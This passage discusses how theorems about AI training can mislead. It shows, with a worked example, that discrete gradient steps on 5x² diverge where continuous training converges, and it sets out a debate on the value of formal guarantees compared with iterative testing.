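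A theorem that assumes continuous training can be correct even though real training, which takes discrete steps, does the opposite. Suppose that training adjusts a single number x to reduce the loss 5x², whose slope is 10x. If x changes continuously, it always moves towards zero. With a step size of 0.25, each step replaces x with x − 0.25 × 10x, or −1.5x, so x moves further from zero every time.

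A defender of theorems answered that such a proof simply has badly chosen assumptions, and that researchers should start from minimal assumptions that describe the actual world, test them, and only then build on them. This works for the step size, because adding the condition that it must be below 0.2 repairs the theorem, and anyone can check whether a training run meets that condition. But it doesn't help with variables nobody has thought of. In the same story, for example, the team's contractors might run the stages of training in the wrong order. The defender also acknowledged that minimal assumptions support weaker conclusions.

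Another participant concluded that researchers should look for ways to try things repeatedly and correct their mistakes, because something will always happen that the proofs did not cover. The defender agreed that data should refine theories but valued formal guarantees because they can apply to systems larger than any tested so far, and to situations unlike those in the tests. The guarantees apply there only if their assumptions still hold. Developers of a larger model can measure the slope of its loss during training and shorten the steps if necessary, but they cannot check whether a student model is able to represent the truth about questions that nobody can answer.
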